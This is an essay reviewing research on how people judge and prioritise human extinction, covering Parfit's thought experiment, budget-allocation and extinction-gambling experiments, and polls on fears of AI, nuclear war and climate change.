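With 8 billion people alive, someone will judge extinction uniquely bad only if she thinks losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 4 billion deaths will say extinction isn't uniquely bad, but she isn't ignoring the future. In Parfit's original version, where 99% of people die, the threshold rises to about 7.8 billion deaths. If future lives count equally and Bostrom's estimate of at least 10¹⁶ of them is right, losing the future is more than a million times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. The question is therefore much better at identifying people who hold something like Bostrom's view than at testing whether someone neglects extinction.

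The best evidence of a bias is that a reminder, a few sentences about the future, roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. If these people already cared about future generations but had not thought of them, their answers to the basic version would have been mistakes by their own standards. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, as one would expect if the usual answer is hasty. But the reminder asked people to consider the long-term consequences, with those words in bold, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans gave the usual answer.

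They may disagree with Parfit. On one familiar moral view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist miss nothing. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. People who think it matters little whether happy people come to exist have less reason to see the absence of future people as a catastrophe.

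But few people seem to hold this view strictly, because the promise of a utopia changed so many answers. For most participants, the value of the future apparently depends on what it will be like. The Americans in the separate survey expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse than others did. So two people could share the same moral views and still answer Parfit's question differently because one is more optimistic.

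People may also value the survival of humanity in itself. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, asked people to compare a population of one million that lasts 300,000 years with a population of one billion that lasts 300 years. Both histories had the same total number of people and the same amount of happiness, but people preferred the longer one. Neither counting deaths nor adding up future lives, as Bostrom does, can explain this preference.

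The answers to the basic version probably reflect both a bias and a moral view. Many people overlook future generations until someone mentions them, which is clearly an error. Many of those who do think about future generations still regard the deaths of existing people as the greater loss, a moral view that is not clearly mistaken.

People may also give the future less weight because it is distant. The catastrophe in Schubert and colleagues' question happens immediately, so distance can't explain a lack of concern about the deaths, but it might explain a lack of concern about later generations. Some evidence comes from a climate change game that Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues published in 2013. Groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a probable loss, and the reward for succeeding arrived after a day, several weeks or several decades. Every group whose reward was decades away failed.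 But most of the benefit of that delayed reward would have gone to other people, so the players may have been indifferent to strangers rather than to the distant future.

### How people rank preventing extinction

Parfit's question compares extinction with another catastrophe, but governments have to weigh preventing extinction against hospitals and schools. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how important it was for society to deal with them. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and, in last place, reducing the risk of car crashes. People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue.

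People gave preventing extinction a low priority even though they did not think extinction was almost impossible. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%. In a sample of 185 Americans, the median person said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. In China, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year over a century, more than three times the number of people who died on the roads in 2025. Many people's own estimates therefore implied an enormous danger, but they did not consider it likely enough to be the highest priority.

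That is not necessarily irrational. Of the 185 Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction might not be worth a large share of the budget. Coleman and colleagues also note that they did not closely examine how much people prioritise existing lives over future ones.

People's answers depended heavily on whether they were shown alternatives. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of the same 185 people agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median person wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, and thought it was spending 2%.

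Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. To make the scale of extinction more obvious, they asked half of the participants to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This seems to have worked, since the median probability of extinction at which people said preventing it should come first fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet participants who had thought about the city gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other current issues than those who had not.

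In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most could do the exercises afterwards, but the lesson had no effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. It lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues think it plausible that people's priorities are relatively fixed and do not follow from their beliefs about probability and harm. The two experiments give some reason to doubt that they are fixed. Both used the same scale, on which negative numbers meant favouring current issues and positive numbers meant favouring extinction prevention. The untreated group averaged +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the lesson experiment two months later. A ranking also doesn't show how much people would give to each issue, so someone who puts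 extinction sixth out of eight might still want to give it a tenth of the money.

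## How people divide money among extinction risks

People may rank preventing extinction below healthcare because they doubt that extinction is likely or that money would do much about it. A few experiments remove both doubts by telling participants how likely each catastrophe is and how much their money would reduce the risk. Participants don't have to recognise a danger for themselves, so their choices show what people do once they know about one.

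### Why survival is a product

Money spent on road safety saves the same number of lives however many people die in house fires, so a government can work out the benefit of each programme separately and add them up. The benefits of reducing extinction risks can't be added this way, because humanity has to survive all of the risks. Deflecting an asteroid achieves little if a plague kills everyone anyway. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

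Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among such risks. Suppose that humanity has a probability sᵢ of surviving risk i if nobody spends anything on it, and that each unit of money raises this probability by aᵢ, which they call the risk's addressability. Spending vᵢ on the risk makes the probability of surviving it

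sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ

and the best plan is the one that makes the product of these probabilities as large as possible.

Spending one unit of money on a risk multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by (sᵢ + aᵢ)/sᵢ, or 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ. The multiplier is largest for the risk with the lowest ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, so the money should go to that risk first. The ratio may be low because the risk is cheap to reduce, which is an obvious reason to spend on it, or because humanity will probably not survive the risk, which is a much less intuitive reason. In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

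For example, humanity might have a 20% chance of surviving a plague, a 60% chance of surviving a nuclear war, and a budget of 1 to spend on improving those chances. Spending it all on the plague would raise the chance of surviving the plague by 40 percentage points, and spending it all on the war would raise the chance of surviving the war by 30 points.

| Spent on plague | Spent on war | Chance of surviving plague | Chance of surviving war | Chance of surviving both |
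|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the plague and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the war. Each unit of money spent on a risk raises its ratio by 1. Spending the whole budget on the plague therefore raises its ratio only to 1.5, still below the war's, so the war should get nothing. Humanity's chance of survival is then 36%, compared with 30% if the money is split equally, which may feel more prudent.

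Splitting the money is sometimes right. If humanity had only a 30% chance of surviving the war, the war's ratio would be 1. The best plan would then be to spend 0.5 on the plague, which raises its ratio to 1, and divide the other 0.5 equally between the two. The plague would get 0.75 and the war 0.25, for an overall 18.75% chance of survival. Splitting the whole budget equally or spending it all on the plague would give 18%. Elga and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind gives the best division for any number of risks if the budget is too small to eliminate any of them.

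The right division doesn't depend on how bad extinction is, because every catastrophe in the problem results in extinction. So someone who cares only about people alive today should divide the money the same way as someone who cares mostly about future generations.

### Dividing an imaginary $100 million

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in this way. They asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three projects, each addressing a different disaster. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. The researchers wrote 120 of these problems, with probabilities ranging from almost 0 to almost 100%, and gave each person six. Across two experiments, 2,072 people finished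 the task and passed an attention check.

People made two errors. One was to spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one project gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83, equivalent to a split of 68%, 21% and 11%. People's divisions averaged 1.03, equivalent to 50%, 30% and 20%. The comparison appears to use the average division for each problem, so it may exaggerate the error. If half of the participants put everything on one project and half on another, the average would be an even split between the two, which nobody chose.

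The other error was to respond too little to poor odds of survival. People gave far too little money to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and too much to most of the others. They were right to give more to risks that money would reduce a lot.

Elga and colleagues also looked for a simple rule that would describe what people did. In the rule they chose, a person considers the chance of survival and the addressability separately instead of dividing one by the other. Each risk gets a score

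wᵢ = −βₛ × (sᵢ as a share of all the s values) + βₐ × (aᵢ as a share of all the a values)

and receives money in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. The weights βₛ and βₐ describe how strongly the person responds to each consideration. In the first experiment, the weights that best matched people's choices were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for addressability. When the researchers fitted the same rule to the best possible divisions, the weights were 3.63 and 2.98. So people gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, but gave survival only about 27%.

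For the plague and the war, the rule with people's weights puts about 70% of the money on the plague. This gives humanity a 33% chance of surviving both, which is better than an equal split would give but below the 36% possible with the best split. This is a rough illustration, because the weights come from problems with three risks. The rule works well with the heavier weights, when its divisions correlated at 0.87 with the best ones, so most of the problem is that people respond too little to the numbers. Low weights also make people spread money more evenly, since someone who ignored both considerations would give every risk the same amount.

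People may have misunderstood the task and tried to maximise the sum of the survival probabilities instead of their product. Anyone who did that should have put all the money on the most addressable risk, but this did not match the data. Or they may have understood the problem but been unable to do the arithmetic. Elga and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by rewording the problems. One group read how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of it happening. Another group also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster. In the example above, this number would be 3 for the plague and 1.5 for the war, so a participant would only have had to find the largest number to know where the money should go first.

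Neither version helped. People divided the money much as they had in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90 between the old divisions and the new ones. If anything, they did worse, as the correlation between their divisions and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both versions. The multipliers also seem to have confused people, since about 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues report that the average amounts did not differ between versions, but this is uninformative because three shares of a budget always average one third.

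### Gambling with extinction a hundred times

Players in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) saw the results of their choices, whereas Elga and colleagues' participants never found out whether humanity survived. The researchers gave 157 people a series of 100 choices between two gambles. The safe gamble had a 50% chance of winning a penny. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of winning 10 pence and a 5% chance of "extinction", which turned a piggy bank on the screen into a mushroom cloud and stopped the player from winning any more. Players who went extinct kept their earlier winnings in the Keep version and lost them all in the Lose version.

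The risky gamble pays 4.75 pence on average, 4.25 pence more than the safe one. In the Keep version, its drawback is a 5% chance of losing whatever the player would have won later. It is therefore worth taking only when those later winnings are below

4.25 / 0.05 = 85 pence

The best strategy is to play safe 56 times and then take the risky gamble on each of the last 44 choices. A player who does this has about a 10% chance of surviving to the end, since 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10. In the Lose version, extinction also costs the player the money already won, so the best strategy is to take more risks early, while there is little to lose, and fewer as the winnings build up.

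People understood the difference. They took more risks towards the end in the Keep version and fewer in the Lose version. Halfway through, they chose the risky gamble about 47% of the time in the Keep version and 10% in the Lose version. Maier and colleagues were surprised by how closely people in the Lose version followed the best strategy, which takes a computer to work out. In that version 57% survived, compared with 67% under the best strategy, but with a group of 67 people that difference could be due to chance.

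In the Keep version 23% survived, more than twice as many as under the best strategy. This is the reverse of neglect, because these players gave up money to avoid an extinction that was worth risking. But it doesn't mean they judged the timing well. *Decision making under extinction risk*, a fuller account of the task with three experiments, concludes that people generally choose sensible kinds of strategy but make several mistakes in carrying them out. They chase losses, respond too little to how much is at stake, and overlook the money they could still have won. Overlooking that money is like overlooking future generations when judging how bad extinction would be, except that the players overlook their own future.

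These players could avoid extinction only by turning down a gamble. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players could buy protection instead. The game again had 100 rounds, and players who went extinct lost all their winnings and any chance of more. The risk of extinction was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, depending on the round, and every 2 pence a player spent halved that round's risk.

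If a player has £1 at stake, counting both her winnings so far and what she can expect to win later, halving a 10% risk saves her 5 pence on average, which is more than the 2 pence it costs. Halving it again, from 5% to 2.5%, saves 2.5 pence, so that is worth paying for too. A third halving would save only 1.25 pence, less than it costs. She should therefore spend about 4 pence on a 10% risk, 2 pence on a 5% risk and nothing on a 2.5% risk, which leaves all three at 2.5%.

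The players spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy. This resembles the even spreading that Elga and colleagues found, since people in both studies seem to have varied their spending less than the differences between the risks justified. The overspending on the smallest risk is also evidence against a general reluctance to pay for protection from unlikely disasters, because these players could have kept the money.

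### Whether people fix the worst problem first

An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict Elga and colleagues. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) studied people who needed two independent things to go right, such as winning two draws to earn a bonus. Suppose one draw has a 20% chance and the other 40%. Raising the 20% to 35% is as good as raising the 40% to 70%, because either change makes the overall chance 14%. People tended to prefer improving whichever requirement was less likely, a habit the researchers call the worst-first heuristic. Lewis and colleagues had expected people to prefer the second improvement, because 30 points sounds like more than 15.

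People preferred to improve the less likely of two requirements across nine experiments with 3,653 participants. In one, participants could improve their odds of winning a small bonus by repeatedly typing "ab". They agreed to do this 59% of the time when it improved the less likely requirement and 49% of the time when it improved the more likely one, although the benefit was the same. In another experiment, improving the more likely requirement was better, but people were still less willing to work for it. When people had to choose between two equally harmful reductions, 59% chose to reduce the more likely requirement.

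The heuristic was strongest among managers. Lewis and colleagues asked them to imagine that their company needed to finish both the sensors and the software for a self-driving car by a deadline. One team was "pretty unlikely" to finish, while the other's chances were "a bit like flipping a coin". Of the 67 managers in the final sample, 87% chose to help the team less likely to finish, although helping either team would have benefited the company equally. The sample is small, partly because the researchers stopped recruiting early once the result was clear.

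In both sets of experiments, people didn't simply pick the largest gain in percentage points. Lewis and colleagues found that people care too much about the worst odds, whereas Elga and colleagues found that they care too little. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers who think like their participants may put too much money into the gravest threat to humanity and neglect lesser threats that would be easier to reduce. Policymakers who think like Elga and colleagues' participants may instead put too little into the gravest threat.

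The difference may come from how far apart the odds were. In the example with 20% and 40%, one percentage point on the less likely requirement is worth two on the other. With survival chances of 4% and 40%, it is worth ten. People may give the worst risk roughly the same extra weight whether its odds are poor or terrible, which would be too much when two risks are fairly similar and too little when they are very different. This explanation fits a finding by Lewis and colleagues that the preference for improving the less likely requirement weakened as the improvement offered for the more likely one became a larger multiple of the alternative.

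The form of the choice may matter too. Lewis and colleagues mostly made people choose one improvement or decide whether to work for it, so they couldn't spread their effort evenly, while Elga and colleagues let them divide a budget. Attention could also be a factor, because Lewis and colleagues excluded many participants for careless or hurried answers, and in several experiments those participants leaned towards improving the more likely requirement. None of these explanations has been tested directly, so it would be rash to predict how people would misallocate a real budget.

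As a remedy, Elga and colleagues propose showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the overall chance that humanity survives, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. Lewis and colleagues had earlier tried something similar. When people had to choose which requirement to improve, 64% chose the one less likely to be met. When others chose between the two complete lotteries that would result, they split evenly, which is reasonable because the lotteries were equally good. But in another experiment, just telling people the overall chance did not remove the preference, so comparing whole plans may be important.

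### From the experiments to real budgets

The survival chances in Elga and colleagues' problems were often much worse than most estimates of humanity's real chances. In one example, the disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding all three. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the product structure makes only a modest difference when humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving each risk. If the chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the 90% is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to the 99%. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century typical, and these imply at least an 80% chance of surviving any particular risk. If those estimates are roughly right, ignoring the odds of survival would be a fairly small mistake, and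 addressability, which people respond to better, would matter most.

Spreading money evenly could still be a serious mistake, but only if each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Elga and colleagues told participants to assume this, but acknowledge that it is usually unrealistic. The first million dollars spent on pandemic preparedness, for example, may pay for cheap measures not yet taken, while the hundredth million may achieve much less. When returns fall like this, dividing money among several risks makes more sense. People who spread the imaginary $100 million too evenly may have been applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

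The stakes were also tiny or imaginary. Elga and colleagues' participants earned $3 for taking part, and players of the extinction games risked bonuses they had built up a few pence at a time. Someone who divides an imaginary budget carelessly might be more careful with a real one. Nearly all the participants were also members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say researchers should repeat their experiment with policymakers before making strong recommendations to governments.

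No study in this group asks people to divide money between an extinction risk and an everyday one. Coleman and colleagues' ranking of issues, which included car crashes, comes closest, but it involved no budget, and participants had to rely on their own beliefs about how likely extinction is. The experiments on dividing money can explain why people might spend an existential risk budget badly, but not why the budget might be too small. The players who bought protection from extinction spent freely on small risks, but they were protecting their own winnings, whereas someone who pays to prevent human extinction gets only a minute share of the benefit.

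## What surveys show about concern and attention

The experiments on imaginary budgets show how people respond to a danger a researcher has just described, but not how much they worry about extinction on an ordinary day. Pollsters ask about that worry directly, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with neglect. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other polls give a very different impression, and the wording of the question seems to matter a great deal.

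### How likely people think extinction is

Most people give a fairly low number when researchers ask them to estimate the chance of human extinction. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American estimate for the coming century was 5%. Specialists don't necessarily give higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That figure covers only one cause, but it gives little reason to think that the typical person badly underestimates the danger.

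Most polls instead ask people to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and the results sound much more alarming. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports an October 2025 Yahoo News survey in which YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In that survey, 53% said somewhat or very likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran about seven months later. Only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The two polls covered slightly different groups, but a gap this large probably comes more from the wording.

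Other answers in the Yahoo survey also suggest that people had not thought very hard. Android Central reports that 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Because these shares total 124%, at least 24% of people must have given both answers. Someone could believe both if they took "somewhat likely" to mean, for instance, a one in three chance, but it seems more likely that many people agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

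Pollsters rarely ask when people expect extinction to happen. None of these results about AI includes a date, so a person who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years can give the same answer as a person who expects it in five, even though the first has a much better reason to focus on everyday problems.

### Catastrophes and everyday fears

Chapman University regularly asks Americans how much they fear a long list of things, some catastrophic and some ordinary. These are some results from *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

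| Fear | Share who were at least "afraid" |
|---|---|
| Corruption in government | 69.1% |
| Serious illness of a loved one | 58.9% |
| Collapse of the economy or the financial system | 58.2% |
| American involvement in a new world war | 55.3% |
| Russian use of nuclear weapons | 53.7% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% |
| AI taking over people's jobs | 49.2% |
| Unemployment | 44.6% |
| Local effects of climate change | 41.5% |
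| Falling seriously ill oneself | 41.2% |
| Seasonal flu | 19.3% |

More people on this list feared a Russian nuclear weapon than feared losing their job or falling seriously ill, so people don't worry only about familiar dangers. However, none of the items is about extinction. Someone who fears a Russian nuclear weapon may be picturing a single bomb on a Ukrainian city, and Ord suspected that people fail to distinguish that from a war that ends civilisation. The 2026 survey has the same limitation. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money for the future.

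Fear of nuclear weapons also outlasts heavy news coverage of them. In ten surveys since January 2019 reported by AP-NORC (2026), between 45% and 54% of Americans chose one of the two highest of five levels of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The share was 51% in February 2026, and almost the same for Russia's and China's programmes.

A few polls mention extinction explicitly. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans picked up to three things they thought most likely to cause it. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). Bees dying out was picked by 11% and zombies by only 3%, although films have shown zombies overrunning the world far more often than they have shown bees dying out. Most people can evidently discount implausible plots, even if films influence what they imagine.

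Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change (56% to 12%), but the two parties were nearly level on nuclear war. Concern about AI has become more political. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%.

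The latest polls also coincided with prominent warnings about AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. A senior safety researcher then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news outlets around the world carried the story. In a Politico poll that month, 63% of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026), including people who thought the risk only moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Without an identical question from August, we cannot tell how much of this concern came from the warnings. The split between liberals and conservatives suggests that many people interpret such warnings through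 their politics.

People also seem to keep their worries about humanity separate from their worries about themselves. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but in the August 2025 survey only 22% of employed Americans were very or fairly worried about what AI would do to their current job. Similarly, a quarter of Americans told YouGov that climate change was likely to cause human extinction, yet few expected it to do them great personal harm. The two beliefs are compatible if extinction is a long way off, so the lack of dates is again a problem.

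### Agreeing that a risk is a priority

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll later that year for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 70% of US voters agreed. People who cite this result sometimes treat it as proof that the public has recognised the danger.

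Agreeing with the statement, though, doesn't require anyone to say what should rank lower. Some people will agree with almost any sensible-sounding sentence, particularly one that experts have signed. In Jain's poll three years later, voters had to choose their top two issues, and only 6% chose AI. Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern for extinction in general, with far more support when people judged it alone than when they ranked it alongside healthcare and education.

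In Jain's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% therefore both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. Another 4% made AI a top issue without saying that extinction was likely, so most of the voters who cared most about AI presumably cared about something else, such as jobs. These numbers are rough because of rounding, but they fit with a Quinnipiac University Poll from September, in which 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

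Ranking outside the top two is weak evidence that people neglect an issue. If a poll offers 20 issues and everyone picks two, the average issue gets 10%, and most of the 18 that each person leaves out still deserve government action. A voter might also believe that extinction is likely but that no politician can do anything about it. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

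An open question is a stricter test because people have to think of the answer themselves. One British survey asked people to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came up in 58% of the answers, nuclear weapons in 42%, pandemics in 37% and AI in about 9%. But the question itself mentioned extinction. To find out how readily extinction comes to mind, a pollster would have to ask people what worries them most and see whether anyone mentions it.

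### Whether worries crowd each other out

Extinction may come to mind so rarely because more pressing problems take its place. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber used a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. For example, concern about climate change fell after the 2008 financial crisis. If the hypothesis is right, a society with enough everyday trouble will have no worry left for existential risks.

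The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether a new worry displaces existing ones, because a frightening new threat reached nearly everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was. Answers to three did not change significantly, and the average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

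In the middle of the pandemic, 55% of survey respondents said climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world, while 33% said Covid-19 was. Similar shares named each as the bigger threat to Britain.

Evensen and colleagues note that there was also a lot of climate news between the two surveys, including the school strikes and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. They doubt this, because Covid-19 was much closer to people's own lives, and because people who had heard about the strikes or the fires changed their views no differently from people who hadn't.

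*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed. It mentions some evidence that worry about the climate fell during the pandemic, and other work showing that it falls during armed conflicts. Worries may therefore compete to some extent. But if the pool of worry were fixed, a new worry as large as the pandemic should have displaced much of the rest, and the views of the people Evensen and colleagues surveyed barely changed.

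Attention to climate change fell sharply, though most people still thought it was just as serious. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million tweets from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets about Covid-19 made up only 1.5% of all tweets, which by itself would have reduced the climate share only to about 0.143%.

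*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same thing on a larger scale. It tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China said they were worried about and paying attention to, along with news coverage and Twitter. As Covid-19 took up more attention, climate change got less, but worry about climate change did not decrease. If anything, worry about both rose together. Some people saw the pandemic and climate change as connected, but this did not fully explain the joint rise. The paper concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, the person most associated with the original hypothesis, was a co-author.

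AP-NORC's surveys offer another small test of whether people have a fixed pool of worry. The share of Americans highly concerned about North Korea's nuclear programme was 45% just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and 51% a month later. The rise could be chance, but if the pool were fixed, we would expect a fall.

All of this research concerns threats that were already well known. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would make it hard to dislodge. A risk that people have just heard of may be easier to push aside. The findings on attention still seem relevant to existential risk, because an unfamiliar danger must first get people's attention. A person can be willing to worry about engineered viruses but go for months without any reminder that they exist.

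### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction often claim that the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing racial bias. If they are right, existential risk crowds everyday dangers out of the finite pool of worry, rather than the other way round. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

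Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the third and largest experiment, they gave separate ratings for whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

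People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. This was true in every group, including the one that had just read about the end of humanity. This view is reasonable, since some of the immediate harms have already happened.

People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of the immediate harms. This looks like extreme scope neglect, but a scale from 1 to 10 leaves very little room for the difference, because someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 can give extinction no more than a 10.

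The headlines about extinction did have some effect. In the first and third experiments, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was inconsistent:

- In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was smaller and could have been chance.
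- In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi had allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment the difference disappeared.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction headlines do not systematically distract people from present harms. Their results are evidence against a finite pool of worry, in which people who become more worried about extinction worry less about bias or misinformation. The pandemic studies had already made that idea doubtful. The experiments provide much less evidence about attention, because participants could rate every risk highly and the researchers drew their attention to the immediate harms by asking about them. Front-page space and parliamentary committee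 time are limited, so extinction could still displace other subjects there without making any reader less concerned about them.

The results also give little support to the hope that alarming news will make the public take extinction seriously. Five headlines in a row moved people's answers by about a quarter of a point, and Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect immediately. By contrast, people who chose to attend a Harvard talk on the subject had a median estimate of 50% before it began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so audiences at such events are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

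### Which messages about AI move people

The paper *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

The paper gives several possible reasons. People avoid thinking about death. They underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes rapid progress in AI hard to believe in. And a message about extinction has no connection to the reader's own life, whereas a parent who hears that a chatbot may harm her child knows immediately why it matters to her. These reasons are plausible, and the last fits the gap between people's fears for humanity and their fears for themselves. But comparing messages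 can't show which reasons are right, because a message about jobs differs from one about extinction in all of these ways and many others.

The organisations behind the test openly want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for messages that would get people to act. This affects what the result means, though it doesn't make the result wrong. A person might find extinction far more important than unemployment and still see no point in signing a petition about it. The quality of the writing also matters, since a clumsy paragraph about extinction could do worse than a good one about children.

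They argue that everyday concerns can make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for laws that reduce its risks more generally. If that is right, voters thinking only about their jobs could help reduce an existential risk, depending on which laws are passed. A rule requiring independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful model might address both everyday concerns and existential risk, while a subsidy for retraining laid-off workers would do nothing to prevent extinction.

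### From concern to budgets and votes

In surveys, the American public already supports strong measures on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

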